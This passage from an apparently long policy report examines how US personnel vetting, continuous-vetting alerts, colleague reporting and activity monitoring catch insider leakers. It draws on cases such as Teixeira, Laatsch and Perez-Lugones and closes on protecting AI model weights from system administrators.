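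The best evidence came from the State Department's own computer records, which showed that Lemma had copied more than 100 classified documents onto discs since July 2022 and had opened intelligence reports without any request for technical help. But the department did not recognise what was happening until 2023. Tucker (2023) reports in *U.S. contractor originally from Ethiopia arrested on espionage charges, Justice Department says* that it learned of the possible removal of documents during a 60-day security review. The department had ordered the review after the arrest that April of a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman accused of another leak. Without that unrelated case, Lemma might have continued for longer.

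Returning to the old reinvestigations would probably not have helped. Lemma had been a contractor since about 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance by 2020, so a five-year reinvestigation would probably have come due in 2024 or 2025, after his arrest, as would the five-year questionnaire.

### Recruitment through job offers

Lemma seems to have been a willing helper from the start, but other people begin with what looks like ordinary paid work. In April 2025 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, warned that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing online as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks to recruit current and former federal employees. The *SEAD 3 Toolkit*, which ODNI produced to help agencies introduce the directive, had already included posters about deception on social media and about foreign agents who pose as legitimate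 contacts or colleagues.

Recruiters can search online profiles for useful people, as any employer might. An administrator's profile may mention a clearance, a government customer and the systems they run. A supposed consulting firm might first offer to pay for a short report on cloud computing trends, based only on public information. Later requests could become more specific, until the administrator is describing a particular agency's network. By then the administrator has taken the firm's money and may be afraid to tell a security officer.

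The directive's contact rule works badly at the start of this process. Sending a résumé involves exchanging personal information, so it would be reportable if the administrator knew that the recruiter was foreign, but a false identity hides that fact. The administrator must also report any attempt, by anyone, to obtain classified information or other information that the law prohibits disclosing. That duty may apply only after several harmless assignments, and it might not cover questions about unclassified model weights.

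Former staff may no longer have a duty to report under the directive. An administrator who loses a job and finds no other cleared work also drops out of continuous vetting, and may be especially open to a consulting offer at that point. They may still remember how a system works and who else has access to it.

Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, argues that agencies need to recognise when people use résumés, recruiting and professional relationships to seek sensitive information, but without making it harder to hire the people they need. Self-reporting is more promising here than in Lemma's case, because an administrator who has received a strange job offer has usually done nothing wrong and has little reason to hide it. A quick report could also help the security officer warn colleagues who received the same offer. Self-reporting depends,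 however, on people believing that a report won't count against them.

### Foreign relatives and fair treatment

That belief is especially important for people with family abroad. Having foreign relatives is lawful and common. Foreign influence was the most common issue in the Top Secret investigations that EASI Consult described, while known spies are rare. So nearly everyone with a foreign tie in their file must be loyal, and the tie alone is very weak evidence of whether a particular administrator will leak anything.

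Lemma's case does show that foreign ties can matter. His connection to Ethiopia appears to explain both what he looked for and whom he gave it to, and an investigator who ignored it would have had trouble understanding his behaviour. The adjudicative guidelines already set more precise criteria than birthplace, namely the country involved, how close the relationship is, and whether it could force the person to choose between a relative's interests and those of the United States.

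If agencies treated all naturalised staff as suspects, they would lose applicants who speak languages and know countries that few other Americans do, including some of the people best able to understand intelligence about those countries. Those who stayed might report less, leaving the government knowing less about foreign contacts than before. An administrator who sees a colleague lose an assignment after mentioning a cousin overseas may think it safest to say nothing about their own relatives.

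Broad suspicion based on nationality can also mislead investigators. Peter Williams, an Australian, sold his employer's tools to a Russian broker, but an investigator concerned about his nationality would have looked for ties to Australia, a US ally. Snowden was born in the United States, so his nationality would not have raised suspicion.

A fairer test would judge everyone's conduct by the same standard. An administrator who hides a trip or an approach by a foreign official should have to explain it, wherever their parents live. Lemma's work gave him no reason to copy dozens of intelligence reports about Ethiopia, and that would have been true regardless of where he was born.

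## Political views, grievances and reports from colleagues

Political opinions leave even fewer official records than foreign friendships. Banks and courts don't record who has lost faith in the government, and most people who lose faith in it never leak anything. The clearance rules deal mainly with what people do about their views, so they depend on someone noticing and reporting that conduct.

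### What the allegiance and conduct guidelines cover

Guideline A of ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) covers allegiance to the United States. No test can prove allegiance, so adjudicators look for evidence against it, such as:

- taking part in, supporting or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States;
- association or sympathy with people who commit or attempt such acts;
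- association or sympathy with people who use violence or other illegal means to influence a government, obstruct officials, take revenge for perceived wrongs or stop others from exercising their rights.

Under Guideline A, putting another country's interests above those of the United States also raises a concern. This clause was new in 2017, and Henderson (2019), a clearance specialist, argues that it belongs under the separate guideline on foreign preference. He reads Guideline A as a rule about unlawful speech and unlawful action.

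An administrator who marches against a war or criticises the president online has done nothing on this list. But the guidelines protect political opinion only by implication. They forbid discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability and sexual orientation, but do not mention politics. "Sympathy" is a vague word, and adjudicators must resolve doubts in favour of national security. An administrator who praised a protest group whose members had broken the law might therefore be questioned about it. The administrator would have a stronger case if they had not known of the group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them, or had joined briefly out of curiosity.

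Guideline E covers personal conduct, which includes dishonesty, poor judgement and unwillingness to follow rules. An administrator who lies to an investigator about belonging to a lawful political group can lose a clearance over the lie, even though the membership was harmless. The guideline also covers disruptive or violent behaviour, repeated rule-breaking and serious misuse of an employer's time or resources. Adjudicators can combine small concerns that would not be disqualifying on their own. They can also discount a claim that is unsupported or comes from an unreliable source, which gives some protection against a colleague with a grudge.

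### Belief, grievance and intent

The table applies these guidelines to things that a colleague might hear an administrator say or see them do.

| What the colleague notices | Type of sign | Effect on a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| "This government is doing terrible things." | Belief | None by itself |
| "They gave my promotion to an idiot." | Grievance | None by itself, but disruptive behaviour at work could count |
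| "Someone should put these files online, and I might." | Stated intent | A serious concern that needs prompt follow-up |
| The administrator keeps opening files unrelated to the job after an order to stop | Conduct | A concern whatever the person believes |

Beliefs and grievances are too common to identify a leaker, and many people who are rebuked at work never leak anything. But a belief or grievance can help explain a case afterwards. Disgruntlement was the main motive for some of the spies in Herbig's study, and Snowden's mass downloads followed a rebuke at work.

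A stated intent to leak is much stronger evidence, though colleagues may take it for a joke. It is also rarer, because someone who seriously plans to leak has good reason not to mention it at work.

### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch seems to have told only the foreign government he wanted to help about his intentions. He was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where his work included monitoring the agency's systems for leaks. He had joined as a civil servant in 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance.

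In March 2025 the FBI received a tip about an email offering classified information to a friendly government. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, the sender rejected "the values of this administration" and so offered to hand over intelligence reports. That opinion is lawful and millions of Americans would share it, but handing over the reports would be a crime.

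Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info* adds that Laatsch attached pictures of two identity badges and claimed to know how the DIA monitored its users. He had hidden his name and photograph on the badges, but investigators identified him from what was still visible. An FBI agent then posed as an official of the foreign government and questioned what Laatsch was doing. Laatsch replied that it would be wrong to do nothing in his position.

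In late April he copied classified reports by hand at his desk over three days. Good Morning America reported that video from inside the building showed him folding the pages and hiding them in his socks. On May 1 he left a thumb drive in a park for the supposed official. A week later he asked for citizenship of the other country and said he did not need money. FBI agents arrested him on May 29 after he handed over more documents.

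He pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, to transmitting national defence information. Belmore (2026) reports in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* that he faces up to life in prison and that the court will sentence him on January 27, 2027. The FBI controlled both handovers, so no foreign government received the material.

Published accounts of the case mention nothing that his agency noticed before the email. They describe no debts, suspicious travel, quarrels at work or worried colleagues. He had no need of money, so a credit check would not have helped. The DIA may have seen signs that never became public, but the known facts include very little that continuous vetting could detect.

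Laatsch's choice of recipient did more to expose him than any vetting check. ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, reports that Germany, the country he approached, alerted the United States. It compares him with Jonathan Toebbe, whom the FBI caught after he offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil and Brazil reported him. A hostile government would probably have accepted the offer and kept quiet. Laatsch had told the undercover agent that he expected to notice if his own agency opened a case on him.

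### Who sees a contractor's behaviour

Laatsch worked for one organisation, which also ran his workplace and its security. With a contractor, several organisations may each see only part of the person's behaviour. For example, an administrator might work for a subcontractor but look after servers in a government building.

| Who | What they might notice | Where their report should go |
|---|---|---|
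| Government staff in the building | Arguments, odd questions, unusual hours | Their own agency's security office |
| Cleared colleagues from the company | The same things, plus private remarks | The company's facility security officer |
| The company's managers | Complaints, disputes over pay, discipline | The facility security officer, and through that officer DCSA |
| DCSA | Record checks and reports it receives | Its own reviewers and investigators |

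Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements*, a company must report adverse information about cleared employees to the agency that oversees its security, usually DCSA. Reports must not be based on "rumor or innuendo". If the employee works at a government site, the company must also send a copy of the report and its outcome to the site's security contact. The company must promptly report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI in writing.

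Cleared employees also have reporting duties, which can cover other people's behaviour. The University of Alabama in Huntsville, for example, tells its cleared staff to report behaviour that might affect a co-worker's ability to function in a national security job. Each company must also appoint an official responsible for insider threats, who can be the facility security officer.

These duties require the company to report to the government, but the same section of the regulations does not require the government customer to tell the company what government staff have seen. The managers who could question or reassign the administrator may therefore know the least about the administrator's daily behaviour. A subcontractor must share some of its reports with the main contractor, such as those about an inability to protect classified material, but it does not have to share ordinary adverse information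 about an employee.

The ban on rumour protects employees from gossip but also makes weak signs harder to combine. One government employee may have heard the administrator rage about a policy, a colleague may have seen the administrator open an unrelated folder, and a manager may know about a dispute over pay. None of these would justify much of a report on its own. The folder matters most because it concerns the administrator's conduct with protected files, but the colleague who saw it opened may not realise that anyone else is worried.

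The company also has a commercial reason to hesitate to report an administrator, since it could lose someone the contract depends on. To limit this discretion, the regulations require companies to track security violations, look for patterns and apply a graduated scale of discipline.

### What Teixeira's supervisors saw

Even people in the same unit can fail to report what they know. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained classified computer systems. The FBI believes he began posting secrets to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, as early as February 2022. Agents arrested him on April 13, 2023, and he later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

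The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions on which members of his unit noticed a problem.

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told his supervisor but wrote nothing down |
| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note, without checking that he did; wrote a memo; ordered him to stop |
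| October 25, 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to draw on secret information | Ordered him to stop again; wrote another memo |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo; told more senior squadron leaders; gave security officials a much milder account |

The security officials never received the memos, so they did not investigate further. The inspector general found that three people had understood their duty to report and deliberately did not. Members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact".

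The rules also confused people. Some guidance allowed them to report to a supervisor, but incidents involving this kind of intelligence had to go to a particular security official. Some colleagues thought that a Top Secret clearance and a login entitled him to read anything on the network. The unit had encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered, which made it harder to tell when his curiosity had gone too far.

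Teixeira's unit also did not know that his background investigation had found some negative information before he received his clearance in June 2021. It had learned only that the decision was favourable. The inspector general thought his supervisors might have acted faster had they known about the concerns.

According to the inspector general, a proper report could have ended Jack Teixeira's leaks several months earlier. He had apparently been posting for about five months before the first incident, so a report could not have prevented the leaks entirely. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that his supervisors did not know about the posts and that the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

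His colleagues had repeatedly seen him, a computer specialist, reading material that his job did not require, after he had been ordered to stop. Better reporting of such behaviour would not require colleagues to know or judge a person's political beliefs. But people must trust security officials to respond in proportion, or they will keep writing memos that lead to no action.

### The contractor arrested in October 2026

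Ian Brinksman, a contractor arrested on October 23, 2026, is accused of leaking CIA reports to a journalist he was dating. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), he joined a government agency in 2020 and moved in 2022 to one of its contractors, where he developed software for systems integration. He held a Top Secret clearance with access to especially restricted intelligence.

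The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) describes a November 2025 email in which the contractor told a friend he was finding fulfilment in helping a journalist he was dating start a foreign policy publication. Prosecutors allege that he opened five classified reports unrelated to his duties between March and October 2026. The journalist published articles on Israel and the war with Iran that contained matching information. The published accounts of the FBI affidavit quote no political statement by him, so if the allegations are true, personal attachment is at least as plausible a motive as ideology.

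The relationship was lawful and would not have appeared in a credit file or arrest record. A colleague might have known about it and seen no reason to report it. The CIA referred the case to the FBI, whose agents compared access records for the reports with records of visits to the journalist's website from the government facility. No more than six people had visited the site, and agents identified only Brinksman as having viewed all five reports and all five articles.

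The civil liberties group Defending Rights and Dissent called the charges an attack on the First Amendment because the information was of great public interest (quoted in Gosztola, 2026, *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*). That argument concerns whether the alleged leak should be a crime. An agency could accept that the public benefited and still want to know why a software developer was reading those reports.

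### Checks of public social media

Some people post their grievances or intentions publicly. In December 2015, Congress directed the use of relevant social media information in clearance decisions, according to ClearanceJobs. Security Executive Agent Directive 5, ODNI's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (May 2016), permits agencies to check public posts but does not require them to.

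The agency needs the person's signed release before collecting anything. The information must relate to the adjudicative guidelines, so a reviewer has no business collecting posts about an administrator's favourite candidate. "Public" includes material that anyone can obtain by subscription or purchase. Investigators may not:

- ask for passwords or make someone log in to a private account;
- send a friend request, follow the person or get somebody else to do so;
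- deliberately collect other people's posts, unless a national security concern or a duty to report a crime justifies it.

If a post looks disqualifying, investigators must make thorough efforts to confirm that it belongs to the right person, then expand the investigation to resolve the issue. An agency cannot take action against someone based solely on an unverified post.

Coverage can vary even between people with the same clearance. An agency that checks social media must still accept clearances from agencies that don't, so an administrator can move to one of its contracts without ever having had a social media check. DCSA's seven categories of alert also don't include social media.

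### Whether to screen more widely

Supporters of wider screening argue that vetting should not ignore what people say publicly. Huth (2016), in *How social media can help spot insider threats*, welcomed the directive but wanted it to go further. Huth was an executive in the part of the credit bureau TransUnion that sells information services to governments, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. The argument still has some force, because a public threat of violence or an offer to disclose secrets would deserve attention, and the next questionnaire might be years away. A foreign recruiter can also read an administrator's angry posts and may contact the administrator before anyone in the government notices.

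Yet public posts would probably have contributed little in the three cases above. Laatsch made his offer in an email. Teixeira used a chat group, and if it was closed to outsiders, an agency could not have joined it by deception. Brinksman allegedly passed on information by telephone. The journalist wrote publicly that she accepted leaks, but under the directive, investigators generally cannot look at posts by a cleared person's partner. Searching private messages might find more, but it would mean intercepting the conversations of millions of people who are not under suspicion.

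Posts can also be misattributed or misread. An account may use a false name or belong to someone else with the same name, and a sarcastic remark can look like a threat. Software can search posts quickly, and the directive encourages automation, but a person still has to establish who wrote a post and what it meant. Reviewing thousands of ambiguous posts would take investigators' time away from the alert cases already waiting.

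The free-speech objection is the most serious. If a system treated hostility to the current administration as a warning sign, it would flag a large part of the workforce, and a different part after each change of president. Officials could also use it to punish opponents. Even if none did, employees who feared being punished might delete their social media accounts or stop complaining openly at work. Colleagues would then be less likely to notice when ordinary anger turned into a plan to do harm.

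A narrower search for threats of violence and offers to disclose secrets would avoid much of this harm, if a person checked each result before it affected anyone's clearance. It would seldom catch a careful leaker. With an administrator like Teixeira, agencies would gain more by making sure a security official receives the second memo about someone reading files they shouldn't.

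## How often an alert would point to a leaker

Some of the leakers described so far left records that could have caused an alert, and others left almost none. A reviewer also needs to know how likely an alert is to concern someone who is leaking or about to leak. Official figures don't give that likelihood, but a rough calculation from them suggests it is about one in 17,000 for new alerts from cleared industry.

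### What the government counts

Each quarter the Performance Accountability Council publishes how many people are enrolled, how many alerts DCSA has reviewed, how many of those contained information that nobody had reported, and how long background investigations take. It does not publish how many alerts ended in a warning, a suspension or a revocation, or how many people later caught leaking had an alert first. DCSA could probably work out how many leakers had an earlier alert, since there are few known leakers and it could look up each one's file.

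Counting the alerts that concern administrators would be harder. The details ODNI lists for its own checks include whether someone is a contractor or a government employee, but not what the job involves. In early 2026 DCSA updated the tool agencies use to set a position's risk level. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the tool now gives each position an identifier, which agencies can link to a person's vetting and personnel records. If agencies start using the tool for contractors' jobs, DCSA might be able to count alerts by type of work.

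### A rough calculation

The Performance Accountability Council's report for the second half of 2025 gives the only published rate, an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. At that rate, the 948,000 industry employees that Jamison reported would produce about 10,700 alerts a quarter, or 43,000 a year.

The rate covers everyone enrolled, including civil servants and members of the armed forces, so the calculation has to assume that contractors cause alerts equally often. It needs two more assumptions, for which there is little evidence:

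- Five contractors start leaking each year. Herbig's study found 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or between two and three a year, and not all of them were contractors. Five therefore leaves some room for people whom nobody has caught.
- Half of them cause a new alert that year. In Thompson's small study, 19 of 40 spies had a financial problem of the kind that a record check might find, though not necessarily in the year they began.

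On these assumptions, 2.5 leakers a year would cause an alert. If each causes only one, about one alert in 17,000 (43,000 divided by 2.5) would point to a leaker. The table shows how this figure changes with the assumptions.

| New leakers a year | Share who cause an alert | Leakers with an alert | Alerts for each such leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 86,000 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 171,000 |
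| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 8,600 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 1,700 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 860 |

Even if there were 50 new leakers a year and each caused an alert, a reviewer would see more than 850 alerts about other people for each alert about a leaker. The main reason is the low base rate, the share of the group who are leakers. Five in 948,000 is about one in 190,000.

The system's sensitivity is the share of leakers who cause an alert. Vetting produces 1.13 alerts per hundred people each quarter, or about 4.5 a year, so about 4.5 percent of leakers would have an alert in a given year even if leaking had no connection with debts, arrests or anything else in the records. The 5 percent sensitivity in the table is therefore barely better than chance.

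At 50 percent, leakers would be about eleven times as likely as other people to cause an alert, so an alert would raise the chance that someone is a leaker from one in 190,000 to one in 17,000. Nearly every alert would still be a false alarm about leaking, even if it was accurate about a debt or an arrest.

The reviewer would also have no easy way to pick out the alert that pointed to a leaker, because a leaker's missed loan payments look like anyone else's. DCSA could flag more leakers by lowering the thresholds for an alert, but that would also add false alarms. Suppose it doubled the number of alerts and flagged 60 percent of leakers instead of 50. Reviewers would then have about 29,000 alerts for each leaker, and two of the five leakers would still cause none.

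Focusing on a smaller group in which leakers are more common would help more. Suppose administrators make up 5 percent of cleared industry and cause alerts as often as their colleagues but, because of their access, account for a fifth of leakers. About one in 4,300 of their alerts would then concern a leaker, four times the rate for industry as a whole. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, but the possible improvement is a good reason for DCSA to record which alerts concern people with administrator privileges.

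The alert rate is less of a problem than the other assumptions. If contractors' true rate were half or double 1.13, one in about 8,600 or one in 34,000 alerts would point to a leaker. The estimated number of undiscovered leakers could be off by much more than a factor of two.

### Alerts have other uses

The calculation covers only one purpose of alerts, which is finding leakers. Continuous vetting is also meant to find drunk driving, violence, serious debt and other signs that someone may be unreliable, and most of these have nothing to do with leaking. An alert about an administrator's arrest for assault is useful if it leads the company to deal with a dangerous employee. Such an alert would have been useful in the case of Aaron Alexis, whose violent incidents went unnoticed between investigations.

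This is a good defence of the system as a whole. If one in twenty of the 43,000 alerts uncovered a problem that needed action, that would be 2,150 cases a year. The true share is unknown because the council does not publish outcomes.

By the same defence, 17,000 alerts per leaker need not mean wasted work. Reviewers would have to read most of those alerts anyway, and a leaker who loses access because of an unrelated arrest can no longer copy anything. Some leaks may have ended this way without anyone knowing. But this is a weak reason to rely on alerts to protect something as valuable as model weights, because an agency would be counting on the leaker to get into a different kind of trouble first.

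### How much sooner problems come to light

The best-known evidence for continuous vetting is DCSA's estimate that it finds problems, on average, three years earlier for Top Secret holders and seven years earlier for Secret holders. The Performance Accountability Council published these figures without a method, a sample size or a margin of error.

DCSA probably compared the date of each alert with when the person's next reinvestigation would have been due. If so, an alert about a Secret holder's arrest three years into a ten-year cycle would count as a gain of seven years. That comparison assumes the reinvestigation would have found the arrest and nobody would have reported it in the meantime.

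A stronger test would compare enrolled people with similar people who were not enrolled during the same period. Researchers could do this with public trust staff, because some agencies enrolled theirs long before others. They could compare how soon each group's arrests and serious debts came to light, although the agencies that enrolled first may differ from the rest in other ways.

The estimate is probably roughly right for arrests and debts, since continuous checks should find them sooner than a check every ten years. It is much less informative about leaks, because an alert could arrive seven years before the next reinvestigation and still come a week after an administrator had copied the files. To measure warning time for leakers, DCSA would have to compare the date of the alert with the date of the first theft.

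### What agencies and contractors told GAO

Congress ordered GAO to survey the people who use the system. GAO published its first survey in May 2025. All 45 federal agencies it questioned replied, and together they employ about 80 percent of federal personnel. GAO also surveyed a random sample of 626 contractors, of which 300 (48 percent) responded. It weighted their answers to account for differences between contractors that responded and those that did not, so the contractor percentages are estimates for contractors in general. The agency results apply only to the agencies that took part.

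The table combines the "somewhat" and "significantly" answers to two questions. The first was about how Trusted Workforce 2.0 had affected the ability to manage risk when bringing in new staff. The second, put only to agencies, was about the ability to reduce risk when deciding how to respond to continuous vetting alerts.

| Answer | Contractors, new staff | Agencies, new staff | Agencies, alerts |
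|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 22% | 51% | 73% |
| No change | 45% | 27% | 5% |
| Reduced | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 25% | 13% | 15% |

The 45 percent of contractors who saw no change were asked about new staff, while continuous vetting mainly concerns people who already have access, so their answers are not a judgment on continuous vetting. The agencies' answers about alerts are more relevant, and 29 of the 40 that answered saw an improvement. But these were officials' opinions of a system they had helped to introduce, and GAO did not check them against cases.

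Contractors were also poorly placed to judge, since only about 12 percent collected any performance figures on personnel vetting. When GAO asked them to describe the greatest benefits in their own words, 97 of the 221 that answered mentioned faster processing, which let them put people to work sooner. Only 12 mentioned better information, and 43 saw no benefit.

About 32 percent of contractors found it at least somewhat challenging to learn what had caused an alert, and 35 percent said the same of learning its status. Roughly a third had not yet begun to do either, so about half of the rest had difficulty. A security officer who does not know why an administrator has an alert cannot compare the alert with what colleagues have noticed at work.

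The answers date from around September 2024, before DCSA began adding contractors to Rap Back and before it ended reinvestigations. GAO must repeat the survey every two years until 2029, so later surveys could show whether contractors' views have changed.

### How reliable the figures are

Much of the government data that could provide better evidence than opinions is poor. In its December 2025 audit, GAO examined 305 statistics that seven agencies had to supply to ODNI for the third quarter of fiscal 2024, recalculating most of them from individual case records. It found that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, together 63 percent of the total. Half of the inaccurate ones were wrong by at least 50 percent.

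Some errors were large. The Treasury reported starting 51 Top Secret investigations of government staff, but its case records showed six. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions about contractors, but GAO could find only 142. Agency officials said they had included decisions that followed continuous vetting alerts, which ODNI's instructions exclude from that figure.

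Most of the errors in the timing data came from one mistake at DCSA. ODNI wanted averages for the fastest 90 percent of cases, measured from start to finish. DCSA instead dropped the slowest 10 percent again at each step, which made every step look faster than it was. The mistake affected 95 percent of clearances completed across the government, and the resulting figures went into public progress reports from 2020 to 2024. DCSA has since corrected its method. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, the Performance Accountability Council started counting all cases. Investigations for high-risk positions that quarter averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases and 82 days for all cases.

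ODNI requires agencies to report the average time they take to decide alert cases that need investigation. GAO could examine figures from six agencies and found that two had reported inaccurate figures and four had incomplete data. Agencies must also report how long it takes to remove someone's access after a confirmed alert that points to an imminent threat. Six of the seven agencies had incomplete data on this measure. DCSA reported nothing because its computer systems do not record the information.

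An alert that did point to an administrator about to copy model weights would be useful only if somebody closed the account in time. DCSA could not provide an average for how long that takes.

The seven agencies in GAO's audit account for more than 90 percent of people with clearances, but GAO did not choose the agencies or the statistics at random. For most of the figures, it could show only that two numbers disagreed, not which was right. It did not test the rate of 1.13 alerts, so that number may be accurate.

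GAO also found that ODNI used the data to assess progress only on speed. GAO considered ODNI's broad goal for vetting, to establish and maintain a trusted workforce, too vague to measure results against. ODNI officials replied that new performance measures would let them assess progress better. ODNI neither accepted nor rejected GAO's four recommendations, but objected that it did not have the infrastructure or expertise to audit agencies' data. The Performance Accountability Council has said that ODNI will address the recommendations. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reported that in July 2026 GAO was still pressing ODNI to act on personnel vetting.

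DCSA has set itself a similar task in its 2026 strategic plan, where it promises to make its faster vetting permanent and "prove the quality" behind it. Checking how many known leakers had an earlier alert would be an inexpensive first step.

### The "Poor" rating

The government's Performance Accountability Council grades each goal of the reform on whether agencies are meeting performance targets and deadlines. It rates risk management "Poor", which means that agencies are falling significantly short. The grade does not estimate how many untrustworthy people remain in the workforce.

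Risk management was rated "Fair" at the end of 2025 and fell to "Poor" in the first quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council explained both grades in the same words, saying that the reform had greatly improved agencies' ability to find and resolve problems but that adoption had been too slow. Public trust enrolment, however, had since stalled at 35 percent. Enrolment picked up in the next quarter, but the grade stayed at "Poor", this time because improvements to continuous vetting itself were delayed.

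Slow enrolment has little effect on cleared administrators, who are already enrolled. They are affected more by the wait for stage 2.0 and its additional data. That data could raise the share of leakers who trigger an alert, but it could also produce many more alerts about everyone else.

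## Activity monitoring and the protection of AI model weights

Record checks can reveal trouble in a person's life, while user activity monitoring records what the person does on a computer, where data theft usually takes place. Computer records exposed Abraham Lemma's copying and helped the FBI identify Ian Brinksman, who is accused of leaking CIA reports. Monitoring may be the only system that can detect a theft by an administrator who has no debts, arrests or unexplained trips.

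### What agencies record

The basic rules for agencies come from Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, dated February 4, 2014. As ODNI explains, the directive covers any device that accesses government information, and the purpose is to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations. Every agency should be able to:

- record keystrokes;
- capture the full content of applications, including email, chat, and data moving in or out;
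- capture what is on the screen;
- follow a document after its name or location changes;
- link all of this activity to a particular user.

An agency with thousands of users could not read all the data that activity monitoring produces. Software has to pick out unusual events, such as a large transfer or a search unrelated to someone's job, and an analyst then decides whether there is an innocent explanation. As with record checks, a threshold that is too low produces more false alarms than the analyst can handle.

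### Who must monitor and who learns the results

Executive Order 13587 requires agencies with access to classified information to run insider threat programmes. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps agencies set them up, treats monitoring as only part of a programme. Its *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) has a separate chapter on combining monitoring results with other information and responding to them.

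Contractors have similar duties. The federal rule in the eCFR requires the facility security officer to be an integral part of the company's insider threat programme, even if another official runs it.

However, a contractor does not always have to do the monitoring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, requires monitoring on any classified computer system, but only by companies that hold classified information themselves. A company that only supplies cleared staff to a government site has no such system to monitor, so the agency has the computer logs while the company knows about the administrator's pay disputes and disciplinary record.

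According to DCSA's *Insider Threat*, the agency inspects the programmes of the companies it oversees to check that they meet the minimum requirements, and it is developing a way to judge how mature the programmes are. Collins (2026) reported in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* that DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025 and recorded 815 violations. That September, 1,032 vulnerabilities remained unresolved. GAO criticised the agency for not using advanced analytic tools to help its field staff assess regional risks.

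The people who decide on clearances do not normally watch any of this activity and learn of it when someone reports it. If a company's analyst finds that an administrator has opened files without a work reason, the security officer should report the finding to DCSA, which can consider it under the guidelines on protected information and the use of information technology. If the government runs the system, the government's own security office must report the finding.

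The report can fail to arrive if the analyst accepts that the administrator was doing maintenance, or if a supervisor deals with the matter informally, as Jack Teixeira's did. Criminal investigators may also want to keep a case quiet while they gather evidence.

### Why administrators are harder to monitor

Monitoring software can easily flag an accountant who copies ten thousand files at night, but an administrator might do the same thing every week to make a backup. Administrators also open unfamiliar folders, change permissions and move data between machines, so their normal work includes much of what would look suspicious in anyone else.

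An analyst therefore needs to know what the administrator was supposed to be doing. Comparing activity with approved work orders makes a transfer with no matching task stand out. Lemma was allowed to open other agencies' portals only after a request for technical help, so the lack of requests was good evidence against him.

Administrators may also maintain the monitoring equipment, so a separate team should control the logs and the alarm rules, and no administrator should be able to approve their own exceptions. That team also needs supervision, since Nathan Laatsch's job at the DIA included monitoring users.

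### Aurelio Perez-Lugones

The most relevant recent case involving a cleared contractor administrator is that of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, who is accused of copying intelligence reports and giving them to a Washington Post reporter. He had held a Top Secret clearance since 1995, first in the Navy and then as a contractor. The Justice Department describes him as a systems engineer who worked on contracts for the intelligence agencies.

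*Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, by FBI agent Matthew Johnson (2026), set out the evidence for searching the reporter's home. The accused man worked in a secure room in a different contractor's building in Annapolis Junction, Maryland. He had administrator privileges for maintaining computers and networks, and his duties did not include reading intelligence about the foreign country in the first report.

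The dates below come mainly from the FBI's allegations.

| Date | Alleged event | Related article |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | He passes courses on handling classified information and on unauthorised disclosure | |
| October 28 | He prints material from a Top Secret report | October 31 |
| November 5 | He prints a summary of a Secret report | November 11 |
| December 4 | He prints material from a Confidential report | December 8 |
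| December 12 | The FBI begins watching him every day | |
| January 5, 2026 | He views another Secret report | January 6 |
| January 8 | He sends the reporter photographs of classified documents; the FBI arrests him | January 9 |

His employer's records were important evidence. The company could retrieve copies of printed pages as well as file names, and it recovered the report he had printed on October 28. The Post's first article quoted three of the four bullet points at the end of that report, and the fourth was illegible in his printout.

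It is less clear that the employer caught him. The Intercept's *FBI’s Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) credits the print records with pointing investigators towards him. At ClearanceJobs, Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, argues that the company's insider risk programme detected the activity, as it was meant to. But Johnson does not say when the company retrieved the pages or why it looked. The Post article could have come first, since an agency that sees its report quoted in a newspaper can check who opened it.

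The arrest came 72 days after the first alleged printing. The FBI's daily surveillance began on day 45, after three of the five articles had appeared, and continued for almost four weeks. Johnson explains that agents were looking for meetings with the reporter, but they saw none. Waiting may have strengthened the criminal case, but two more articles that allegedly used the suspect's material appeared after the surveillance began.

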